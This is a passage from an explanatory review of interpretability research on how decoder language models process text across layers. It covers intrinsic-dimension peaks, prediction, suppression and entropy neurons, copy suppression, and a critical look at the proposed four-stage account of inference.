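A ratio of 1.41 implies about 2 dimensions and a ratio of 1.035 about 20. (Cheng and colleagues fit the whole distribution of ratios, but the principle is the same.)

They measured the intrinsic dimension of the last token's vectors in 20-token passages, using five 32-layer decoders. The vectors have 4,096 numbers, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. It rose at about layer 6 or 7 in four of the models and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. It stayed low with shuffled text, and in Pythia the peak grew during training, so the peak depends on learned processing of coherent text. The passages with similar vectors at the peak were different from those with similar vectors in the first layer.

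Cheng and colleagues report that the peak roughly separates layers where syntactic and semantic probes do poorly from layers where they do fairly well. They took the probes from the same collection of sentence-level tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used on BERT. Because the boundary is the same for both kinds of task, the result doesn't support the idea that syntax comes before semantics, but the boundary is too approximate to rule that idea out.

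OPT was the exception, with the peak running from about layer 17 to layer 23. It was the only one of the five models with learned absolute position embeddings, and Busigin and Pinter found that models of this type need more layers to join word pieces. This might delay all processing that depends on whole words. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and OPT also differs from the other models in other ways.

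### Which layer gives the best features

If the middle layers build general features, their vectors should also be useful for other tasks. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts, using vectors from each layer of two decoder families (Pythia and Llama 3), BERT and the non-transformer Mamba. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer's vectors worked better than the last layer's. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

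Picking the best layer for each task favours the intermediate layers, because there are many of them and one may win by chance. But the averages over all the tasks show the same pattern, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The more important question is whether the middle layers are especially good or the last layer is especially bad. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialized for the training task, as Voita and colleagues had seen in small models. The result is therefore good evidence that useful features exist by the middle of the stack, but weaker evidence that the middle layers create them.

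Skean and colleagues also found a "compression valley", a dip in entropy, in the middle layers of the decoders, but only mild changes in BERT. This dip can coexist with the peak in dimension because the two measures differ. The entropy is computed from the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along each direction. Suppose one direction has 90% of the total and 90 others share the rest equally. The entropy is then about 1.1 bits, roughly the same as for two equal directions, although the vectors vary in 91. A few dominant directions can therefore keep the entropy low even when the vectors vary in many others. One of Skean and colleagues' measures also compares the tokens within a single text, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of different texts.

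### Words that are neither input nor prediction

The paper that introduced the J-lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, comes from the AI company Anthropic and appeared in 2026. The J-lens estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce at any later point, and not only as the next token. For each layer, the researchers averaged the effect of small changes in the vector on the final layer:

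$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the same or a later position, and the average is over a thousand prompts. Applying $J_\ell$ and then the usual normalization and unembedding gives a ranked list of words.

These lists were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. In the layers above, they contained words for what the model was working on, until they switched to the next token in the final few layers. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

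The early layers may look noisy partly because of the method. $J_\ell$ replaces all the layers above $\ell$ with one average linear map, which is a cruder approximation when there are more layers to replace. Even in the readable range, the J-lens missed most of the model's features. With the captured part suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. The middle layers therefore contain both content in the form of words the model could say and at least one other kind of content.

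### One stage or several processes

The table compares the depths that these studies report.

| Finding | Model | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads detect the repeated name and pass on the signal | GPT-2 small | 1–9 of 12 |
| Place and time probes improve | Llama 2, Pythia | First half |
| Intrinsic dimension peaks | Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo, Mistral | About 6–20 of 32 |
| Intrinsic dimension peaks | OPT | About 17–23 of 32 |
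| The answer is readable in English | Llama 2 70B | 41–70 of 80 |
| Most heads that link subjects to facts | GPT-2 XL | 24–45 of 48 |

The ranges begin and end at different depths. In four of the five models, the peak in dimension covers roughly 20% to 60% of the depth, while the English phase in Llama 2 covers 50% to 88%. Most of Cheng and colleagues' abstraction phase would thus fall before the phase that Wendler and colleagues associate with concepts. Different models and texts could account for some of this gap, and measuring both phases on the same prompts in one model would show how much.

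A single layer also does different work at different positions. In GPT-2 small, layer 7 still marks the second "John" as a repeat, and the last position cannot use the result before layer 8. In factual recall, the model adds information about the subject at one position while moving information about the relation to another. Each process has a fixed order because later steps need the results of earlier ones, but the steps of one process don't correspond to those of another.

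The main evidence for a single stage is the peak in dimension, which appears in five model families and disappears when the text is shuffled. But many separate processes could together produce such a peak, since each adds its own features. These processes would also occupy the same layers even if they shared no operation, because most of them need whole words as input and must finish before the model selects a token. Lad and colleagues called this part of the network "feature engineering", which fits if the name refers to a region rather than to one operation.

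## 2022–2026: prediction, suppression and entropy neurons in the final layers

The last layers of a decoder model turn the features built by earlier layers into one logit per token. Neurons in these layers are easier to interpret than neurons lower down, because few or no layers separate them from the output. Multiplying a late neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' logits the neuron raises or lowers. Researchers have identified several kinds of late neuron this way, including some that make the prediction less certain.

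### MLP updates in vocabulary space

An MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron (leaving out a constant):

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i n_i\, w_i, \qquad n_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The input weights $k_i$ determine how strongly neuron $i$ activates, and the output weights $w_i$ are the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a lookup table, where $k_i$ is a key that matches a pattern in the text and $w_i$ is the value stored under it.

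Annotators read the 25 passages that most activated each of 160 neurons sampled from a 16-layer decoder trained on Wikipedia. They found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and in layers 10 to 16 they more often concerned a topic, such as television shows.

Geva and colleagues then applied the unembedding to each neuron's output weights and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the neuron's most activating passage. It almost never was up to layer 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. One neuron in layer 15 ranked "part" first, and "part" came next in 92% of its 50 most activating passages, for example after "owing in large". Some upper neurons therefore link a pattern directly to a next token, though most failed this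 strict test. Single neurons also usually do not determine a layer's output, since in at least 68% of cases the top token of the whole MLP output was not the top token of any neuron in it.

Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined what each neuron does to the prediction. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, then neuron $i$ adds

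$$n_i\,(u_t \cdot w_i)$$

to that token's logit, again leaving out normalization. Adding 0.69 to one token's logit doubles its probability relative to the tokens whose logits stay the same.

Annotators could assign 37% of the top tokens of sampled GPT-2 neurons to a recognizable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In another experiment, researchers chose ten neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at a high value. This reduced the share of toxic continuations from 58.5% to 30.8% on prompts that tend to produce toxic text, but also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one of the successors to *Transformer Key-Value Memories*, compares the neurons with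 the features that a separately trained network extracts from a model.

Neurons can move a token to the top of the distribution by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens. To find out which, Geva and colleagues looked at the ten strongest neurons in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, these neurons added 1.3 to its logit on average. When a token lost first place, they still added 0.1, so it apparently lost because other tokens rose. The researchers concluded that MLPs work mainly by promoting tokens.

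The raw scores are not ideal for this comparison because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 0.1 therefore lowers a token's probability if most other tokens gain more. The last layers also departed from the pattern. In layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and the last three layers of the Wikipedia model, some of the strongest neurons sharply suppressed the leading token.

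### Identifying prediction and suppression neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, turned this kind of reading into an automatic test. For each neuron, they computed the cosine between its output weights and each token's unembedding vector. They then measured the kurtosis of these cosines, which is high when a few values lie very far from the rest, and their skew, which shows on which side those values lie.

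Three invented neurons in a model with 1,000 tokens illustrate the test.

| Effect on the tokens | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 by 1, leaves the rest unchanged | 9.8 | 98 |
| Lowers 10 by 1, leaves the rest unchanged | −9.8 | 98 |
| Raises 500 by 1, lowers 500 by 1 | 0 | 1 |

A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. A prediction neuron (first row) raises the logits of a small set of tokens, and a suppression neuron (second row) lowers the logits of such a set. A partition neuron (third row) splits the vocabulary in two and is recognizable by the high variance of its effects. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a prediction neuron for the numbers 1700 to 2050, which mostly serve as years, and a suppression neuron for tokens containing an opening parenthesis. They also found a partition neuron that raised the logits of tokens beginning with a space and lowered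 the others, thereby influencing whether the next token starts a new word.

Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onward, but at the very end the balance shifted abruptly towards suppression neurons. Five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting weights all showed this pattern. It might have been an artifact of GPT-2 using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters gave largely the same result.

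The test covers only a neuron's direct route to the logits. A neuron halfway up the stack can have a much larger effect through the layers above it, so the label "prediction neuron" describes its direct effect on the logits, which may not be its main function. The weights also don't show when a neuron activates. Gurnee and colleagues checked when suppression neurons activate and found, surprisingly, that they do so far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of year tokens is most active just before a year such as "1970".

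They suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain. The model has many neurons that raise the probability of years and many that lower it. Each is somewhat unreliable, but together they may give a better estimate than any one of them. This explanation fits the activations, but the evidence is correlational. A more direct test would be to remove the suppression neurons for years and measure whether the model overestimates the probability of years.

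### Neurons that recur across training runs

The same study asked how many individual neurons reappear when one trains the same design again from different random weights. Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations on 100 million tokens and found, for each neuron in one model, the most strongly correlated neuron in each of four others. Some high correlations arise by chance among so many candidates. They therefore subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons:

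$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m} \Big( \max_{j} \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_{j} \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)} \Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron in model $m$ and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeded 0.5, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary. By this standard, 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

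Few individual neurons therefore recur across runs, but the shift from prediction to suppression appears in every run. Training seems to determine how much of each kind of work the layers do, but not which neurons do it. A neuron's best match in the other model also tended to be at a similar depth.

Universal neurons that respond to one particular word or word piece were mostly in the first two layers. Those that respond to a property of the previous token, such as whether it contains a comma, were most common in layers 5 to 7 of GPT-2 medium's 24. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Neurons for grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms, however, were not concentrated at any depth. This is only weak evidence against a grammar stage in GPT-2, because the method finds only features that have their own neuron.

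### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also suppress tokens. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, two late heads lower the logit of the right answer, "Mary". Wang and colleagues had called them negative name movers, and it was unclear why a model would learn them.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained the stronger of the two heads, in layer 11, by studying it on ordinary text. The head works in three steps.

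1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. The head attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Repeating a recent word is often a good guess, but earlier layers sometimes predict it too strongly, and the head corrects for this. In the sentence about Mary, the name movers copy "Mary", so the head suppresses "Mary", though not enough to change the answer. The head would look harmful to anyone who studied only sentences where copying is right.

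The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most. For 95.7%, a position that predicts a token attends to that token more strongly than to any other.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from its output. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of the output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model, and did the same after replacing the head's entire direct effect with its average:

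$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{intact} \,\|\, \text{copy suppression only})}{D(\text{intact} \,\|\, \text{head averaged})}$$

The result was 76.9%, an unusually complete explanation of a component's behaviour on general text. The explanation does not cover how strongly the head acts in a given context. The corresponding heads in Pythia models showed the behaviour more weakly.

Copy suppression also helps explain why disabling the three name movers did so little damage. Without them, the suppressing heads have no copied "Mary" to suppress, so they stop lowering its logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to this effect, and the backup heads also contribute.

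### Entropy neurons

Prediction and suppression neurons change the ranking of tokens, while entropy neurons mainly change how spread out the probabilities are. Gurnee and colleagues found an entropy neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium while looking for neurons with large weights. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that has them probably does something useful. Yet this neuron's direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than any other neuron's in the model.

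The explanation involves the final normalization, which divides the vector by its standard deviation before the unembedding:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \, \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. The neuron works as follows.

1. It adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding barely reads, so the product of $W_U$ and the unnormalized vector hardly changes.
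2. The vector as a whole becomes longer, and its standard deviation rises in proportion.
3. The normalization divides by this larger number, which also shrinks the part that the unembedding does read.
4. Every logit shrinks by about the same factor.

Suppose the part that the unembedding reads has length 3, and the neuron adds a vector of length 5.2 at a right angle to it. The new length is $\sqrt{9 + 27} = 6$, twice the old one, so all the logits are halved. Three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 would have had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). With logits of 1, 0.5 and 0, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the entropy rises to 1.02 nats, but the ranking stays the same. Raising the temperature, a setting that divides the logits to make the output more random, has the same effect.

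When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at increasingly high activations, the normalization divided by a much larger number and entropy rose, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron one layer below wrote in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and had the opposite effect, presumably because it cancelled part of what was already in the residual stream. But forcing a neuron to unusual values doesn't show that the model uses it this way, and in some cases a higher activation lowered entropy.

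In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism at natural activations. They first ranked the 768 directions in GPT-2 small by how strongly the unembedding scales them, and found that roughly the bottom dozen have almost no effect on the logits. The entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively to these directions.

They then replaced a neuron's activation with its average in two ways. In the first, the normalization could respond to the change. In the second, they held its scale fixed at the original value, so that only the neuron's direct effect on the logits remained. The share of the effect that passes through the normalization is

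$$1 - \frac{\text{average change in loss, scale held fixed}}{\text{average change in loss, scale free}}$$

where both changes are absolute values. If replacing a neuron changes the loss by 0.10 on average, and by 0.02 with the scale held fixed, the share is 80%. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, holding the scale fixed made no significant difference. For entropy neurons, the share was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models. The mechanism therefore exists in several families, though in some of them it accounts for less than half of what these neurons do.

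Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may encourage entropy neurons to form. A small Pythia model trained with dropout had more directions that its unembedding mapped to near zero than the same model trained without it.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ran a more drastic test by removing the normalization from GPT-2 models, which became overconfident. This would be expected if entropy neurons lower confidence and need the normalization to do so. In the original GPT-2 medium, ablating the three strongest of these neurons had a far larger effect on entropy than on loss. But the neurons do not explain all of the overconfidence. After the ablation, the models with and without normalization had matching entropies, but their losses still differed by about 2%.

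### When entropy neurons activate

Reducing confidence helps only if the model is wrong. For the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation at its average and compared the loss on each token. With the cap, the loss was slightly lower on tokens the model had predicted correctly and much higher on some that it had confidently got wrong. For example, the model wrongly but confidently predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss. The researchers describe this as hedging.

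When a passage occurs twice, GPT-2 can predict the second occurrence by copying the first, and its entropy falls sharply. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the second occurrence, capped the same neuron's activation at its average from the first. Entropy dropped by up to another 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Switching off one of the attention heads that continue repeated text greatly reduced the neuron's activation, so the neuron responds, at least indirectly, to the heads that make the model confident. Capping two other entropy neurons raised entropy slightly.

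### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident Pythia-410M was, the closer its output came to the overall frequencies of tokens in its training data. They then looked for neurons in the last layer that control how close the two are.

If token $t$ has frequency $q_t$, adding $a \log q_t$ to its logit multiplies its probability by $q_t^a$ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This shifts probability towards common tokens if $a$ is positive and towards rare ones if it is negative. To find neurons that work this way, the researchers ablated each one while holding constant the component of the logits that follows log frequency. For some neurons, holding it constant removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss, about 60% in the clearest cases in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B.

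One such neuron in Pythia-410M moves the output towards the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This makes sense if the model already favours common tokens too much. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which are roughly the squared frequencies rescaled. Subtracting each token's log frequency, $\log q_t$, from its logit brings the probabilities back to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and raises the entropy from 0.59 to 0.90 nats.

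The neurons that Geva and colleagues found in 2022, which influenced the leading token, may be related. Some of the most extreme ones, in the upper layers, promoted rare tokens and were most active when the text was very short or the next token was obvious. The two studies used different models and criteria, so this similarity doesn't establish a connection.

### Confidence after fine-tuning

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it as a chat assistant, and this changes how confident its predictions are. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons cause the change. In both the base and further-trained models, it took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten whose effect on the logits varied least between tokens. The two selections overlapped heavily, and the neurons' weight statistics were very similar.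 The paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

This comparison rules out a large change in the neurons' own weights, but further training could still change when they activate by altering the lower layers that drive them. Comparing their activations on the same text before and after further training would show whether it does.

A chat model can also state its confidence in words, for instance by saying it is 80% sure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that the work on entropy and token-frequency neurons concerns output calibration, meaning how well token probabilities match how often those tokens are right. How a model forms a confidence estimate while writing an answer is a separate question.

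### Do the last layers sharpen the prediction?

Gurnee and colleagues proposed that late layers first make positive predictions, and that suppression neurons then leave the distribution "sharpened or made more calibrated". Sharpening and calibrating can be opposite changes. If a model gives 90% probability to tokens that are right only 70% of the time, calibrating it means flattening its output distribution.

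Whether a component sharpens the distribution depends on which token it acts on, as the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0 shows.

| Change | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Raise the first token by 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Raise the third token by 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Lower the first token by 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 1.02 |
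| Lower the second token by 1 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Halve all logits | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |

Suppression can sharpen the output distribution by lowering a competing token or flatten it by lowering the top-ranked one. The available evidence points more to the top-ranked token. Suppression neurons activate most when the token they suppress is about to occur, and in GPT-2's last two layers, strong neurons suppress the top-ranked token.

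The direction of the effect is clearer for copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues subtracted each attention head's output from the final vector and measured the entropy again. Most heads lowered entropy, but the copy-suppression head and two other negative heads raised it. The copy-suppression head also reduced overconfidence. They also write that removing this head makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this result and may be a slip. They leave open whether such heads develop because they reduce overconfidence or whether that reduction is a side effect of correcting careless copying.

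The last layers can still sharpen the prediction overall, even if the components that distinguish them from earlier layers do not. In the 16-layer Wikipedia model, the probability of the eventual top token kept growing through the upper layers, and most of GPT-2's heads make the output more certain. Removing all the suppression neurons in the last few layers at once, with the normalization scale held fixed, would show whether these neurons together sharpen or flatten the prediction.

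## 2024: the proposal of four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues combined findings on word pieces, middle-layer features and late neurons into one account that covers every layer of a decoder model. They proposed that different models go through the same four stages in the same order.

Their 2024 workshop paper covered eight models. A longer revision, with Jin Hwa Lee added as an author, covered 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results below come from this revision. Lad, Lee and colleagues renamed the last stage from "residual sharpening" to "residual calibration" in the published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025). They also changed their description of the account in the abstract from a framework to a hypothesis.

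| Stage | Proposed work | Proposed signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Deleting or swapping layers is catastrophic, and attention does much of the work |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes improve and patching matters more, but the next-token prediction makes little progress |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into plausible next tokens, with many components contributing | Prediction neurons appear, and the output distribution starts to narrow |
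| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features that add noise | Suppression neurons appear, the distribution narrows further, and MLP outputs get longer |

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues began by altering the layers of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and running them on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They either deleted one layer by setting its contribution to zero or swapped two neighbouring layers, for example running them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. They then measured the KL divergence from the intact model's output, the entropy of the new output, and how often the most probable token stayed the same.

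They report that models with a layer deleted or swapped kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy without any further training. The underlying measurement compares the altered model's predictions with the intact model's rather than with the text, so a deletion that replaces one wrong guess with another lowers agreement but not accuracy. The range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probability very widely instead of getting stuck on one token. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and three standard benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

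The last layer gave less consistent results. Swapping it with the layer below was catastrophic in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions, so the failures must have been in Pythia. The abstract nevertheless makes the general claim that interventions on the early and final layers do the most damage.

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) ran a related test on the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, copying one layer's weights into another layer's place and measuring the KL divergence on 100 prompts. The divergence was 2.60 nats for the first two layers and below 0.10 nats for the other 22 pairs of neighbouring layers. Those 22 pairs include the last two layers, yet Garcia also writes that every pair involving the last layer exceeded 2.0. Because of this contradiction, the test doesn't settle what happens at the end of GPT-2. The results for the middle are clearer, with nine of the ten most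 similar pairs lying within the fifth to ninth layers.

### Why swaps do less harm than deletions

In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter, though they call for further experiments. A simpler explanation is that a swap keeps both layers. Let $x$ be the vector that enters a pair of layers, and let $f$ and $g$ be the updates that the two layers add:

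$$\text{intact: } x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$$

$$\text{swapped: } x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$$

$$\text{second layer deleted: } x + f(x)$$

Deletion loses the whole of $g$'s update. A swap changes the result only to the extent that each update depends on whether the other has already happened:

$$\text{swapped} - \text{intact} = \big[f(x+g(x)) - f(x)\big] - \big[g(x+f(x)) - g(x)\big]$$

Suppose $x$ is 1, $f$ adds a tenth of its input, and $g$ adds 0.2. Applying $f$ and then $g$ gives 1.3, swapping them gives 1.32, and deleting $g$ gives 1.1. The swap error of 0.02 is a tenth of the deletion error of 0.2, even though $f$ and $g$ do different things and their order matters.

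Garcia makes a similar argument by comparing two interventions: swapping two layers' weights and overwriting one layer with a copy of the other. Swapping never did more harm than overwriting in any model and pair of layers tested. Little harm from a swap therefore shows that the order of the two layers matters little, but they may still perform different operations.

### Evidence for detokenization

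The failure at the first layer is weaker evidence for detokenization than it appears from the table. Lad and colleagues explain it by treating the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which converts each token into the format that the rest of the network uses. Without this layer, later layers lack information about the current token and receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. On this explanation, the model joins tokens only after the first layer, so the most dramatic result comes from disrupting a step before detokenization.

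Their claim that the first layer depends only on the current token is also too strong, because the layer's attention can already bring in information from earlier tokens. The claim is closer to true for Pythia, which runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP cannot use the first layer's attention output. In GPT-2, the MLP runs after attention and can use its output.

Lad and colleagues also measured how much each position attends to the tokens just before it. In the early layers, attention heads focused on nearby tokens, as they would need to if these layers join word pieces. This focus weakened gradually with depth, so the measure doesn't show clearly where the stage ends.

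Attention sinks may cause part of the decline. Many attention heads put most of their attention on one token, often the first in the text, regardless of its content. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that these sinks limit how much the middle layers mix information between tokens. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the five nearest tokens. If a sink then takes 70% of the total and the other tokens keep their proportions, the five nearest tokens get only 18%, and the head appears much less local. Repeating the measurement without the sink token would show how much of the decline remains.

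In a case study, Lad and colleagues looked for subjoiner heads, attention heads that help build words from several tokens. They compared 16-token inputs whose last four tokens formed one word, such as "circumnavigate" or "shenanigans", with inputs that did not end in such a word. In layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B, one head attended from the word's last token most strongly to its first, but did not do this on the other inputs. Lad and colleagues describe such heads as contributing only to building multi-token words. An attention pattern on two kinds of input can't establish that, and the comparable head in GPT-2 small also links "Jackson" to "Michael".

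The stronger support for this stage comes from interventions on the joining of tokens itself. Kaplan and colleagues disrupted it by removing selected MLP updates, and Busigin and Pinter traced most of it to the second block of Llama2-7B.

### Evidence for feature engineering

To find features that depend on context, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes on Word-in-Context, a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For instance, "bank" means different things in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". In every model, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Over the early and middle layers, the logit lens still gave next-token predictions with high entropy. Lad and colleagues conclude that the features exist by the middle of the model but that it does not yet use them to predict. (They also describe the KL divergence from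 the final output as low in these layers. This must be a slip, because they go on to describe its steady decline from the middle onward.)

However, the probe tests the meaning of a word the model has already received, while the lens shows what the model would predict next. Identifying the sense of "bank" may help little in predicting the next word, and in that case high entropy doesn't indicate whether the model uses that sense.

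The logit lens also decodes lower layers less accurately than the tuned lens, so it may cause some of the apparent lack of progress. Repeating the comparison with tuned lenses would show how much.

### Evidence for prediction ensembling

Lad and colleagues applied the automatic test from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* to all 16 models. Prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and were densest at roughly 85% of the depth. The logit lens predictions approached the final output fastest where prediction neurons were becoming more common. Lad and colleagues interpret this as ensembling, in which many components contribute to the prediction and no single one determines it.

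Comparisons between models only partly support the link. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models, and its divergence from the final output falls less steeply. The best Phi models have 5 to 8 times GPT-2's density of prediction and suppression neurons and 3 to 7 times Pythia's, so GPT-2's density is no higher than Pythia's and is probably lower. But the divergence falls more steeply in GPT-2 than in Pythia, so density alone evidently doesn't explain how quickly a model reaches its prediction.

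To study ensembling directly, Lad and colleagues selected 32 prediction and suppression neurons related to the ending "-ing" in GPT-2 XL. They trained linear probes to predict whether the last token of a 24-token text would end in "-ing" from the neurons' activations at the token before it. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and roughly matched the model's predictions. Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single-neuron probe and sometimes better than the model.

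The model is easier to beat in this comparison because only its most probable token counts. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 30%, and "running", "walking" and "going" 20% each. Its top token does not end in "-ing", although it gives such tokens 60% in total. That total would be a fairer baseline for a probe that only makes a yes-or-no prediction. The result shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but not that GPT-2 combines them in a similar way, because the probe learns its own weights for combining them.

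Lad and colleagues also connect ensembling with the models' robustness. If several components contribute to the same prediction, losing one layer should do little harm. The abstract of *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different explanation. It reports that in five of seven open model families, neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream. This happened on nearly all tokens, most strongly on punctuation and numbers. The size of the correction depended on what the previous layer had added. The abstract proposes that a layer adds several candidate features and that later layers remove the unsuitable ones.

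Suppose layer 10 adds 5 units in some direction and layer 11 normally removes 4 of them. If layer 11 adapts and removes nothing once layer 10 is gone, deleting layer 10 changes the total by only 1 unit. The deletion would do little damage even though no other layer did the same work as layer 10. Small deletion effects are therefore consistent with both ensembling and correction. Measuring how the next layer's output changes after each deletion would help to tell them apart.

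### Evidence for residual sharpening

In about the last 10% of layers, prediction neurons become less common and suppression neurons outnumber them. Lad and colleagues also found that MLP outputs grow to their greatest length in the final layers of all 16 models. They take this to mean that these layers change the prediction more. But the residual stream also tends to grow longer with depth, and the final normalization divides by its size. An update of length 30 changes a vector of length 100 proportionally less than an update of length 10 changes a vector of length 20, so the ratio of the MLP output's length to the residual stream's length would be more informative than the output's length alone.

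Lad and colleagues tested sharpening by running each of five consecutive layers twice before moving to the next, as in 5, 5, 6, 6 and so on. Repeating layers in the second half of a model made the final output less spread out than in the intact model. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores, which they think is probably due to clearer predictions.

This is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than the neuron counts do that later layers can narrow the distribution. But the effect appears throughout the second half of the model, including the layers assigned to prediction ensembling. Repeating a layer that promotes a likely token would have the same effect, even without suppression. Gains from repetition are also not limited to late layers. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), repeating a block of four layers near the middle, without further training,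 improved performance on a set of simple reasoning tasks.

A more basic problem with describing the final layers as sharpening is that they do not always make the prediction more certain. Lad and colleagues observed that entropy generally falls near the end, but in some models it rises again in the last layers. Copy suppression and entropy neurons can also make a prediction less certain. "Residual calibration" fits this evidence better, since calibration can move confidence in either direction. But the published abstract still describes the stage as suppressing irrelevant features, even though suppression neurons tend to activate just before a token of the kind they suppress.

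### From gradual curves to four stages

The evidence for boundaries between the stages varies considerably.

| Proposed boundary | What changes there |
|---|---|
| Detokenization to feature engineering | Attention to nearby tokens declines gradually, with no clear break after the first layer |
| Feature engineering to prediction ensembling | Around the midpoint, lens entropy starts to fall, prediction neurons appear, and layers respond differently to swaps |
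| Prediction ensembling to residual sharpening | In roughly the last tenth, suppression neurons overtake prediction neurons |

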